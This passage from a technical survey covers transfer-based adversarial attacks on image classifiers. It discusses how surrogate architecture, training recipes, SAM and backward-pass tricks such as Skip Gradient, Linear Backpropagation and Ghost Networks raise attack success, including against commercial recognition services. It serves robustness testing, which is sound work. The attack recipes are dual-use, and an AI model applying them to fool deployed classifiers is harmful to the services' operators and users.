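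Perturbations can transfer even between networks with different internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same output for every input but arrange their inner layers differently. The first computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the inner layer. The second multiplies the inner layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and undoes the change in its final weights. Any perturbation of the pixels changes both outputs identically, so it transfers perfectly. A perturbation $\delta$ added directly to the inner layer changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot A^{-1}\delta$, which need not be related. In experiments with image classifiers, perturbations of the pixels transferred but perturbations of the inner layer did not.

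Transfer between image classifiers therefore depends on how similarly they respond to changes in the pixels, which gradient similarity measures. This result does not rule out attacks that target a surrogate's middle layers, because their perturbations still enter through the pixels. However, these attacks also assume that disturbing the surrogate's middle layer disturbs the target's.

### What the accounts predict for tuning and fusion

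If shared features drive transfer, surrogate tuning should work best when it changes the features the surrogate relies on. Training or fine-tuning the weights can do that. Changing only the backward pass leaves the network's predictions, and so the features behind them, unchanged, though it may still bring out the part of the gradient that other networks share. If this explanation is right, any surrogate should also do badly against a target that relies on different features, for instance because the target was trained on different data or with strong adversarial training.

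Under the geometric account, a tuning method that flattens the surrogate's loss surface should help transfer even if the surrogate relies on the same features as before, and it should help more with a perturbation limit of 16/255 than with one of 4/255. But smoothness cannot make up for a gradient that points in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly uncertain labels instead of fully confident ones, made surrogates smoother but reduced transfer because their gradients became less similar to those of the target models.

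Under both accounts, averaging surrogates should help, and the linear example shows why. A second surrogate with weights $(-1, -2, 2, -2)$ has the wrong sign on the first input, so used alone it also lowers the target's score by $4\epsilon$. The average of the two surrogates is $(0.5, -1.5, 2.5, -0.5)$. Its signs all match the target's, so the step lowers the score by the full $6\epsilon$. If the second surrogate is instead $(1, -2, 1, 1)$, both models have the wrong sign on the fourth input, so the average does too, and the score falls by only $4\epsilon$. Fusion removes errors that the surrogates do not share, so its benefit depends on how different they are.

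Nakkiran's attack is output fusion with the sign of the added models reversed, so it seeks a perturbation that fools one network while ten others keep the correct label. Those ten networks differed only in their random starting weights, so even surrogates of a single architecture must each have some adversarial directions of their own. Averaging can cancel these directions, but not any weakness that comes from the shared architecture. The accounts therefore favour surrogates from several architectures over several networks of one architecture when the target has a different design. A self-ensemble should benefit least from cancelling network-specific features, because its members all derive from one trained network. Any gain should come mainly from a smoother loss surface.

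## Choosing and training the surrogate

A transfer attack starts with choosing a surrogate network on which to make the adversarial examples. Public libraries offer dozens of pretrained classifiers, and testers usually choose one by its architecture and accept its existing training. Both the architecture and the training affect the success rate, and the training can easily matter more.

### How much the architecture matters

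*Defense That Attacks* used four small, ordinarily trained networks as surrogates to attack eight larger ones, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack was a momentum method that averages the gradient over darker copies of the image at each step. On average, the targets correctly classified 78.3% of the unmodified photographs. Adversarial examples made on EfficientNet-B0 reduced that to 22.8%, and those made on DenseNet-121 reduced it to 28.5%. MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny were much weaker surrogates, leaving accuracy at about 40%.

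Some of this comes from similarity between the surrogate's architecture and the target's. Examples made on DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201 to about 8% accuracy, while examples made on ViT-Tiny left it at 34%. Examples made on EfficientNet-B0 reduced MobileNetV3, whose design borrows from EfficientNet, to about 5%. The type of network also matters, as examples made on the three convolutional surrogates together left convolutional targets at 27.3% accuracy but the transformer ViT-B/16 at 52.4%.

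Zheng and colleagues examined family resemblance more systematically in BlackboxBench, using three sizes of network from each of four families. ResNet is the classic convolutional design, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design with features borrowed from transformers. ViT relates image patches to one another through a computation called attention, and Swin uses attention only inside small windows that shift from layer to layer. Each of the 12 networks served as both surrogate and target, which gave 144 pairs.

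No network, including the newer designs, resisted examples made on itself. Transfer was substantial within each family but uneven between families, and the split between convolution and attention did not explain the pattern. ConvNeXt was the family whose examples transferred best to ResNet, as expected since both are convolutional. But examples also transferred well in both directions between ConvNeXt and Swin, which uses attention.

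Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment because earlier work had reported unexpectedly little transfer between vision transformers and other networks. The two sets of results are compatible if the gap is specifically between ViT and older convolutional networks. Swin's small windows make it more local than ViT, and ConvNeXt is closer to a transformer than ResNet is, so both probably fall between ViT and the older convolutional networks. A tester who knows only that the target is a transformer therefore knows little about which surrogate to use.

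### Adversarial Divergence

Because architecture predicted transfer poorly, Zheng and colleagues proposed comparing the perturbations themselves. For a clean image $x$, they model the distribution $P_f(\delta \mid x)$ of the perturbations $\delta$ that fool a network $f$. Adversarial Divergence is a normalised form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

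$$\mathrm{KL}(P_f \,\|\, P_g) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P_f}\left[\log \frac{P_f(\delta \mid x)}{P_g(\delta \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the perturbations typical of $f$ become improbable for $g$.

Suppose there were only two kinds of perturbation, and the surrogate's distribution gave them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.04 for a target with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and 1.76 for a target with probabilities of 10% and 90%. The measure predicts that the surrogate's examples will transfer well to the first target and badly to the second.

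Across the 144 pairs, a lower divergence went with a higher success rate. This is not very surprising, because both numbers depend on whether the same perturbations fool both networks. The measure is also hard to use before an attack, because estimating $P_g$ requires perturbations that fool the target, and finding those takes either the target's gradients or many queries to it. An attacker in the strict transfer setting has neither, but could still compare their own surrogates with one another and drop near-duplicates, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. Testers have the target, so they can use the measure to find the public network that most resembles it, which is the surrogate a lucky attacker might choose.

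### Training on slightly perturbed images

Springer and colleagues first found that a little adversarial training makes a better surrogate. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with a range of training budgets, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and used them to attack ordinary networks of other architectures. Untargeted success was slightly higher for budgets up to 1/8, peaking near 1/16, and fell at larger budgets. Targeted attacks gained much more. They mostly failed when made on an ordinary ResNet-50 but did far better when made on one trained with a budget of about 1/16.

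A budget of 1/16 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale would change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by less than a third of one brightness level if spread evenly. The attacks themselves used a budget of 2, which is 32 times as large.

Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to features that more networks share. To test this, they rebuilt pictures from the features of a single ResNet-50, as in their experiment above, and had a separate, ordinary ResNet-50 classify them. The classifier scored 58.3% when the pictures came from another ordinary network, 79.9% when they came from one trained with a budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when they came from one trained with a budget of 1. The features of the mildly robust network were therefore the most widely useful.

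Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall through smoothness and gradient similarity. The loss that adversarial training minimises can be split into the ordinary loss and an extra term:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)\Big]$$

If training has brought the loss at $x$ to a local minimum, the gradient there is zero and the bracket is approximately $\sigma\epsilon^2/2$, the curvature term from the lower bound on transfer. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and does so more heavily at larger budgets. This argument is approximate because training images are rarely at exact minima, but the measured curvature did fall steadily as the budget rose.

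Most of the improvement in smoothness came at small training budgets, while gradient similarity to ordinary targets declined gradually over the whole range. Larger budgets therefore reduced similarity further with little gain in smoothness. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget.

The pattern also held on commercial image-recognition services from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. At an attack budget of 16/255, examples made on an ordinary ImageNette surrogate succeeded 13.4%, 53.8% and 52.2% of the time, respectively. A surrogate trained with a budget of 1 raised these rates to 24.0%, 60.4% and 82.6%. With a training budget of 5, the rates were 16.0%, 53.4% and 60.0%.

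### Augmentation

Zhang and colleagues suspected that similarity falls because the surrogate is no longer trained on the same kind of data as the target. Perturbed images lie slightly outside the range of natural photographs, and a larger perturbation budget allows them to fall further outside it. If this is right, other changes to the training data should also make a surrogate worse.

They tested four common kinds of data augmentation, which alters training data to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Cutout masks part of the image. The fourth method is label smoothing. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent, against VGG-16 at 8/255 for these methods and for the regularisation methods described below. The attack was a plain iterative one, and the surrogates were ResNet-18s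 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNette.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted | ImageNette, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 32.7 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Mixup, probability 10% | 49.1 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Mixup, probability 90% | 27.6 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| CutMix, probability 10% | 37.6 | 8.3 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
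| CutMix, probability 90% | 15.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| Label smoothing, weakest form | 44.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 22.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 93.2 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 33.6 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 94.1 | 65.7 | 58.7 | 28.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 95.5 | 75.7 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 96.6 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 50.0 |

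Applying CutMix with a probability of 10% nearly halved the untargeted success rate on CIFAR-10. Cutout, the mildest of the four methods, left the rate at 71.9% in its weakest form, about the same as ordinary training, and cut it to 53.1% in its strongest. Gradient similarity to an ordinary VGG-16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three. Methods that alter the labels therefore seem to do more harm than those that only remove pixels, which gives some support to the data-shift explanation.

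Augmentation seems to make a network a worse source of adversarial examples whether or not the target was also trained with it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training VGG-16 targets with the same augmentations as the surrogates. An ordinary surrogate fooled the CutMix target 79.5% of the time, against 54.6% for a surrogate also trained with CutMix. The ordinary surrogate also did better against the Mixup and label smoothing targets, and only Cutout showed a small benefit from matching the target's training.

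The strongest augmentations gave the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy and the worst transfer. The most accurate version of a network available for download may be the one trained with the heaviest augmentation.

### Regularisation during training

Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint to training without altering the data. An input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels to the training loss:

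$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A Jacobian penalty does the same with the gradients of the logits. Both discourage the network from reacting sharply to small changes in the image, so they flatten the loss surface around it.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, works on the network's weights. It looks for weights $\theta$ at which the training loss stays low even after the worst nearby change to them:

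$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\hat\theta)$$

In practice, each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Zhang and colleagues found that the input-gradient and Jacobian penalties gave the smoothest surrogates, while SAM gave gradients that agreed best with those of networks trained in other ways. SAM beat the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost to it in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. Combining SAM with one of the penalties generally gave the best results on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, a plain iterative attack on the surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty did better than an attack with momentum and random resizing on an ordinary surrogate.

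It is unclear why SAM improves gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues speculate that SAM trains a single network to behave like the average of many networks, so attacking it is a little like attacking an ensemble. These surrogates also take more work than downloading a pretrained model, because they require suitable training data and an extra gradient computation at each training step.

The training recipe may also account for part of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. ViTs usually train on a very large dataset and then on ImageNet with Mixup and other strong augmentations, the kind of recipe that produced poor surrogates in the experiments above. Zhang and colleagues compared two public sets of ViT-B/16 weights as surrogates, using perturbations of up to 16/255 against six convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained. Attacks made with the standard weights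 fooled the targets 38.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.6% for weights trained from scratch with SAM. The SAM weights were less accurate on ImageNet (80.2% against 84.5%). For ViT-B/32, switching to SAM weights raised the average success rate from 39.3% to 55.0%.

The two sets of weights differ in pretraining and augmentation as well as in SAM, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It does show that a transformer's weakness as a surrogate depends partly on its training. The same caution applies to the 12 networks in BlackboxBench. Zheng and colleagues assumed that training data and objectives were the same across families, but a difference between two families' public weights could still come from their training recipes.

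### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Two recent studies appear to reach different conclusions about whether adversarial training improves a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates beat ordinary ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that robust surrogates did much worse against ordinary targets, and that a surrogate's degree of robustness did not reliably predict its success against robust targets.

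Fenaux and colleagues studied 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist adversarial examples. They ordered the networks by accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the list, and used these ten as surrogates against all the other defended networks, with nine attacks. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

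That is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate trend. It also compared defended networks only with one another, so it does not show whether a mildly robust surrogate beats an ordinary one, which both Springer and colleagues and *Defense That Attacks* tested.

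Other experiments by Fenaux and colleagues do compare ordinary and defended surrogates, and the table shows their results beside those of *Defense That Attacks*. Each result is the average number of extra errors per 100 images that the attack caused, compared with unmodified images. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the one ranked in the middle for robustness, and its "own budget" is the one RobustBench uses for that dataset.

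| | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogate's own budget | 2/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack budget | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary targets | 45.4 | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary targets | 51.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust targets | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
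| Robust surrogate, robust targets | 51.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

The studies agree that a robust surrogate is clearly better against robust targets. In BlackboxBench, too, the most successful surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50, which shares the target's architecture. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary and adversarially trained networks respond to different spatial frequencies (detail at different scales).

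The disagreement is about ordinary targets, and the budgets probably explain most of it. *Defense That Attacks* uses an attack budget eight times the surrogate's training budget, so the surrogate offers little resistance. Fenaux and colleagues use the same attack budget that the surrogate was designed to withstand. Many of their perturbations may not fool even the surrogate, and those that fail there are unlikely to fool another network.

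Zhang and colleagues' tests on commercial services support this explanation, because they vary the attack budget while keeping the surrogates fixed. At 8/255, the surrogate with a training budget of 5 did worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At 16/255, it did better on Amazon's and Alibaba's services and about the same on Baidu's. A larger attack budget thus makes a more robust surrogate worth using. The studies also differ in their attacks and architectures, so budgets may not be the full explanation.

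Even in *Defense That Attacks*, the benefit against ordinary targets depends on the pair of networks. Adversarial training of the convolutional surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary ViT-B/16 under attack from 52.4% to 34.7%, but that of ordinary convolutional targets only from 27.3% to 22.2%. When the surrogate and target came from the same family, it sometimes weakened the attack. Adversarially training DenseNet-121 raised the accuracy of ordinary DenseNet-201 from 8% to 12%, training EfficientNet-B0 raised that of EfficientNet-B7 from 14% to 23%, and training ViT-Tiny raised that of ViT-B/16 from 34% to 39%. Close relatives probably share fragile features that adversarial training removes. A mildly robust surrogate is therefore most useful when the target's architecture is unknown or very different from its own.

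The choice between an ordinary surrogate and a strongly robust one depends on how likely the target is to be defended. Fenaux and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet using one strong momentum-based attack. The ordinary surrogate produced error rates of 58.2% on ordinary targets and 30.0% on defended ones, while the robust surrogate produced 34.8% and 36.4%. Choosing the wrong surrogate therefore lowers the error rate by about 23 points if the target is ordinary but only 6 if it is defended. On these numbers, the robust surrogate is the better choice only when the probability that the target is defended exceeds 78%.

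A tester can use both an ordinary and a defended surrogate instead of betting on one. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks used only ordinary surrogates and so underestimated the risk to defended models. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the best attack on defended targets caused 4.6 extra errors per 100 images with an ordinary surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one.

### What to record about a surrogate

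Two surrogates with the same architecture name can have different weights and accuracies. Zhang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 with an ImageNet accuracy of 84.5%, while the ViT-B/16 in BlackboxBench scores 81.07%. BlackboxBench also contains two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, one with 93.65% accuracy for its query-based tests and one with 95.30% for its transfer tests. A report should therefore give the exact source and version of the weights, preferably with a checksum, because a library can replace its default weights without changing the model's name.

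The report should list the surrogate's training recipe alongside its version. The most useful details are the pretraining data, the augmentations and their strengths, any regularisation, and the norm and budget of any adversarial training. "Adversarially trained" is not specific enough, because surrogates trained at 2/255 and 8/255 can behave in opposite ways against an ordinary target. If the recipe is unknown, as it often is for a downloaded network, the report should record that.

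Testers who train their own surrogates should use several random seeds and report the spread. Zhang and colleagues trained three ImageNette surrogates with the input-gradient penalty. Their success rates against VGG-16 at 8/255 averaged 62.5%, with an error bar of 14.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for ordinary training. With a spread as large as the penalty's, a comparison of two recipes based on one training run each could easily be reversed by a different seed.

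Overlooked preprocessing can invalidate the perturbation budget. Some implementations of MobileNet expect pixel values rescaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. A change of 1 on the rescaled range equals about 128 brightness levels, so an attack that applies $\epsilon = 1$ there is far stronger than one that applies it on the original range, as intended. *Defense That Attacks* added a preprocessing layer to every model that lacked one, so that $\epsilon$ had the same meaning for all models. The record should state the input resolution and the scale on which the budget applies.

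Finally, the report should include the attack's success rate on the surrogate itself at the budget used. If that rate is low, a poor result on the target may only show that the surrogate was too robust for the budget.

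## Tuning a trained surrogate

Many testers start from a network that someone else trained and have neither the data nor the computing time to train another. They can still make its adversarial examples more transferable in two ways. One keeps the weights fixed and changes how the attack computes with them, usually only in the backward pass. The other takes more computation and changes the weights, either by training for a few more epochs or by sampling new weights near the old ones.

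Researchers introduced most of these methods between 2018 and 2024. The original papers used different budgets and targets, and improved on weak plain attacks. Their success rates are evidence that a change helps, but a poor guide to what a current attack achieves.

### One residual block

The first group of methods acts mainly on residual blocks, the units that make up a ResNet. A residual block adds the output of a few layers, called the residual branch, to its own input, which travels along a shortcut (or skip connection):

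$$z_{i+1} = z_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z_i)$$

The ReLU function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. On the backward pass, the loss gradient is multiplied by

$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = 1 + W_2 M W_1$$

The 1 stands for the shortcut. $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU whose input was positive and a 0 for each of the others.

For example, a block with two inputs might receive $z = (1, 1)$. Its branch computes $a_1 = 2z_1 + z_2 = 3$ and $a_2 = z_1 - 2z_2 = -1$, passes both through a ReLU and adds the results to $z_1$. If the gradient arriving from the layers above is $(1, -0.5)$, the shortcut passes it on unchanged. The first ReLU is on and contributes $(2, 1)$. The second is off and contributes nothing, but would have contributed $(1, -2)$ if it were on. The total is $(3, 0.5)$, so if these two inputs were pixels, the sign step would raise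 both.

### The Skip Gradient Method

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, noticed that the two routes through a block are not equally useful to an attacker. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-18 from 5,000 ImageNet pictures and tried them on VGG-19. When the gradient bypassed the last two residual branches and used only the shortcuts there, success rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. Their Skip Gradient Method makes this a matter of degree, with a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

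$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} \;\to\; 1 + \gamma\, W_2 M W_1$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ the example block returns $(1, -0.5) + 0.2 \cdot (2, 1) = (1.4, -0.3)$, and the sign step now lowers the second value. A route that crosses three residual branches keeps only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of its weight, so short routes dominate the gradient. Wu and colleagues believe that the shortcuts carry low-level information that more networks share. The forward pass and the predictions do not change, and the only extra computation is one multiplication per block.

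In their main experiment, ten-step attacks at 16/255 on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 45.0% of the time without the decay factor and 79.9% with it. Against Inception-ResNet-v2, the rates were 19.1% without it and 45.4% with it. Momentum without the decay factor fooled VGG-19 65.4% of the time and Inception-ResNet-v2 41.7%.

The gain depends heavily on the surrogate. Against Inception-v3, the method added about 6 points for a ResNet-18 surrogate and 29 for DenseNet-201, which has far more shortcuts. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the number of shortcuts, though DenseNet-201 was also the best surrogate without the method. Networks without shortcuts, such as VGG, gain nothing from it.

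The best decay factor also depends on the surrogate's architecture. On ResNets, success kept rising as $\gamma$ fell to 0.2, while on DenseNets it peaked near 0.5 and then dropped, presumably because the attack was discarding high-level class information. The best value hardly depended on the target, so an attacker can choose it by attacking another model of their own. Against networks adversarially trained on examples from several models, the method raised one success rate from 12.5% to 31.6%, well below the 45.4% achieved by averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image. Combining the two methods gave 52.6%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extended the method to a broader class of shortcuts.

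### Linear Backpropagation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that adversarial examples transfer because deep networks behave much like linear models. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested this idea by deleting every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They then used the more linear network to craft adversarial examples with a budget of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale (just under 8/255). The success rate of iterative attacks against a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% with the original surrogate to 76.7%. The rate for single-step attacks fell from 39.5% to 28.7%, because deleting the ReLUs had damaged the surrogate's accuracy. Fine-tuning repaired the damage and raised the iterative rate to 91.4%, but training for too long lowered it again.

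Linear Backpropagation needs no fine-tuning because it computes the forward pass normally and ignores the ReLUs only in the backward pass, which amounts to replacing $M$ with the identity. It reached 91.6% on the same target.

Residual blocks need one more change. Without $M$ the branch passes back more gradient, which drowns out the shortcut, and Wu and colleagues had just shown the shortcut to be the useful part. Guo and colleagues therefore shrink the branch to its former size:

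$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} \;\to\; 1 + \alpha\, W_2 W_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|W_2 M W_1\|}{\|W_2 W_1\|}$$

In the example, the unmasked branch contributes $(2, 1) + (1, -2) = (3, -1)$, which has length 3.16, compared with 2.24 for the masked branch. So $\alpha = 2.24/3.16 = 0.71$, the branch passes back $(2.12, -0.71)$, and the block returns $(3.12, -1.21)$. The sign of the second component flips, as it does with the Skip Gradient Method, but here it flips because the gradient now includes the inactive unit's contribution, $(1, -2)$.

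The main ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 5,000 images that every target classified correctly, and 300 attack steps. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, about 13/255, the method raised average success on five other networks from 38.6% to 75.5%. The Skip Gradient Method with its best decay factor reached 52.1%, and combining the two methods gave 78.9%. The method requires no more computation than an ordinary attack.

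The main risk is linearising the wrong layers. Guo and colleagues linearised only the last eight residual blocks of ResNet-50, and the attack's success varied with the layer where linearisation began. Ignoring every ReLU produces the gradient of a network unlike the surrogate or any target.

### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, explained the success of Linear Backpropagation differently. They argued that truncating the gradient cuts the link between the loss and the pixels. Each ReLU with a negative input sets part of the gradient to zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, removes more, since a two-by-two window discards three-quarters of the gradient.

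Experiments on ResNet-50 tested the claim in both directions. Randomly deleting more of the gradient lowered transfer, while randomly changing zeros to ones in the ReLU derivative raised it. Changing all of those zeros, as Linear Backpropagation does, gave the best result. At the max-pooling layer, transfer success peaked when about 30% of the zeros were changed to ones, then declined.

The Backward Propagation Attack replaces these all-or-nothing derivatives with graded ones. For a ReLU with input $a$ it uses the derivative of a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function:

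$$m(a) = \sigma(a)\,\big(1 + a\,(1 - \sigma(a))\big)$$

This is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, and changes gradually in between. In the example, it is 1.09 at $a_1 = 3$ and 0.07 at $a_2 = -1$. The branch then contributes $1.09 \cdot (2, 1) + 0.07 \cdot (1, -2)$, or about $(2.25, 0.94)$, and the block returns $(3.25, 0.44)$. This correction is much smaller than Linear Backpropagation's, and no sign changes in this example.

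For max-pooling, the attack divides the gradient among all values in the window using a softmax:

$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v} e^{t z_v}}$$

In a window containing 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the whole gradient would normally go to the 1.0. At $t = 10$ the four values receive about 87%, 12%, 1% and 0% of it. At $t = 1$ they receive 35%, 28%, 21% and 16%.

Wang, Tong and He used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack nine networks, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their method had an average success rate of 37.1%, compared with 29.3% for Linear Backpropagation and 17.6% for the plain iterative attack. Changing only the ReLUs gave 31.0%, so most of the lead over Linear Backpropagation came from also changing the network's single max-pooling layer. Targeted success on DenseNet rose from 4.5% to 23.8%, but it stayed below 3% on three adversarially trained targets.

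The attack adds little computation, but it needs a surrogate with ReLU or max-pooling layers, so it does not apply directly to transformers. The temperature $t$ also depends on the network and is 10 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-19. The gain was smallest at $t = 0$, which shares the gradient equally.

### Ghost Networks

The three methods above alter one network's gradient in a fixed way. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) instead randomly perturbed one network, in both the forward and backward passes, to produce many variants. They called these variants ghosts because they are never trained or stored.

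For a network without shortcuts, the method applies dropout before every layer. Each value survives with probability $1 - \Lambda$, and dividing by $1 - \Lambda$ keeps the average unchanged:

$$x_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1 - \Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1 - \Lambda)$$

For a residual network it multiplies each shortcut by a random number:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

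The derivative of the block becomes $\lambda_l + W_2 M W_1$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.9$ gives $(2.9, 0.55)$ and $\lambda = 1.2$ gives $(3.2, 0.4)$. The differences are small within one block, but they multiply along the network and change which ReLUs are on in later layers.

The attack usually uses a new ghost at each step, which Li, Bai and colleagues call a longitudinal ensemble. Ten steps then use ten different networks but take no more computation than ten steps on a single network. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on the networks other than the surrogate, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

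| Models attacked | Relative cost | ResNet-50, iterative | ResNet-50, momentum | Inception-v3, iterative | Inception-v3, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| One ghost for all steps | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| 100 ghosts, ten per step | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 | 12.3 | 28.3 |

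A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original because it is less accurate. The benefit comes entirely from the variety among ghosts, and Inception-v3 gained little until the attack used 100 of them. The strength of the disturbance, $\Lambda$, also has to suit the network. Li, Bai and colleagues raised it until accuracy fell by about 10%, which took 0.22 for ResNet-50's shortcuts but only 0.006 for Inception-v3's dropout. Reusing one network's value on another would either have little effect or ruin its accuracy.

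They also compared 30 ghosts of one ResNet-50 with three ResNet-50s trained independently, using the same amount of computation per attack. Momentum attacks crafted on the ghosts succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those crafted on the three trained networks. Adding ghosts of all three networks raised the rate only to 54.3%. The targets included the ResNet-50s themselves, so these rates overstate how well both approaches transfer.

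The method also helps targeted attacks. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), adding ghosts to an attack that already used momentum and input transformations raised the targeted success rate on Inception-v3 from 10.9% to 24.9%, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) attributes the gain to smaller interactions within the perturbation, meaning that its effect depends less on groups of pixels acting together. A perturbation whose parts act separately should still work on a network that responds to only some of them.

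### Collecting weights along the training path

Random disturbances are a crude way to explore the neighbourhood of a trained network. *LGV* (Large Geometric Vicinity; Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) explores it through further training instead. The method trains an already trained ResNet-50 for another 5 to 10 epochs at a constant, high learning rate, half the original training's starting rate. The large steps push the weights out of the valley where the original training had settled. LGV saves the weights four times per epoch, and each attack step uses a different saved network, drawn at random.

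The attack takes almost the same amount of compute as before, but tuning requires extra training epochs and the images to train on. Ten epochs also produce 40 copies of the weights, which take up about 4 gigabytes for a ResNet-50. If memory is short, the tester can average the copies into one network.

The table gives some of the untargeted success rates, in percent, on 2,000 ImageNet images that all the targets classified correctly. Each number is the average of three runs with different surrogates. The ResNet-50 target is a separately trained network.

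| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| The same, with random noise added to its weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Average of the collected weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| LGV with the Skip Gradient Method | 86.9 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 31.7 |
| LGV with momentum and random resizing | 96.9 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 45.4 |

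Random noise helped only if its size fell within a narrow range. The collected weights did far better, and over a wide range of learning rates, though the learning rate is still the most important setting. At a low rate, the network would stay near its starting point and the collected weights would be nearly identical.

Combining the method with others can lower its success rate. Adding the Skip Gradient Method lowered success on ResNet-50 by more than 8 points, and adding Ghost Networks lowered success on every target by about one to three points. Gubri and colleagues conclude that both take little compute but are poor substitutes for changing the weights, and that skip connections matter less for transfer than Wu and colleagues had claimed. The table supports this only in part, since the Skip Gradient Method still added 6 points against Inception-v3, the target least like the surrogate.

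### Why flat regions of weight space should help

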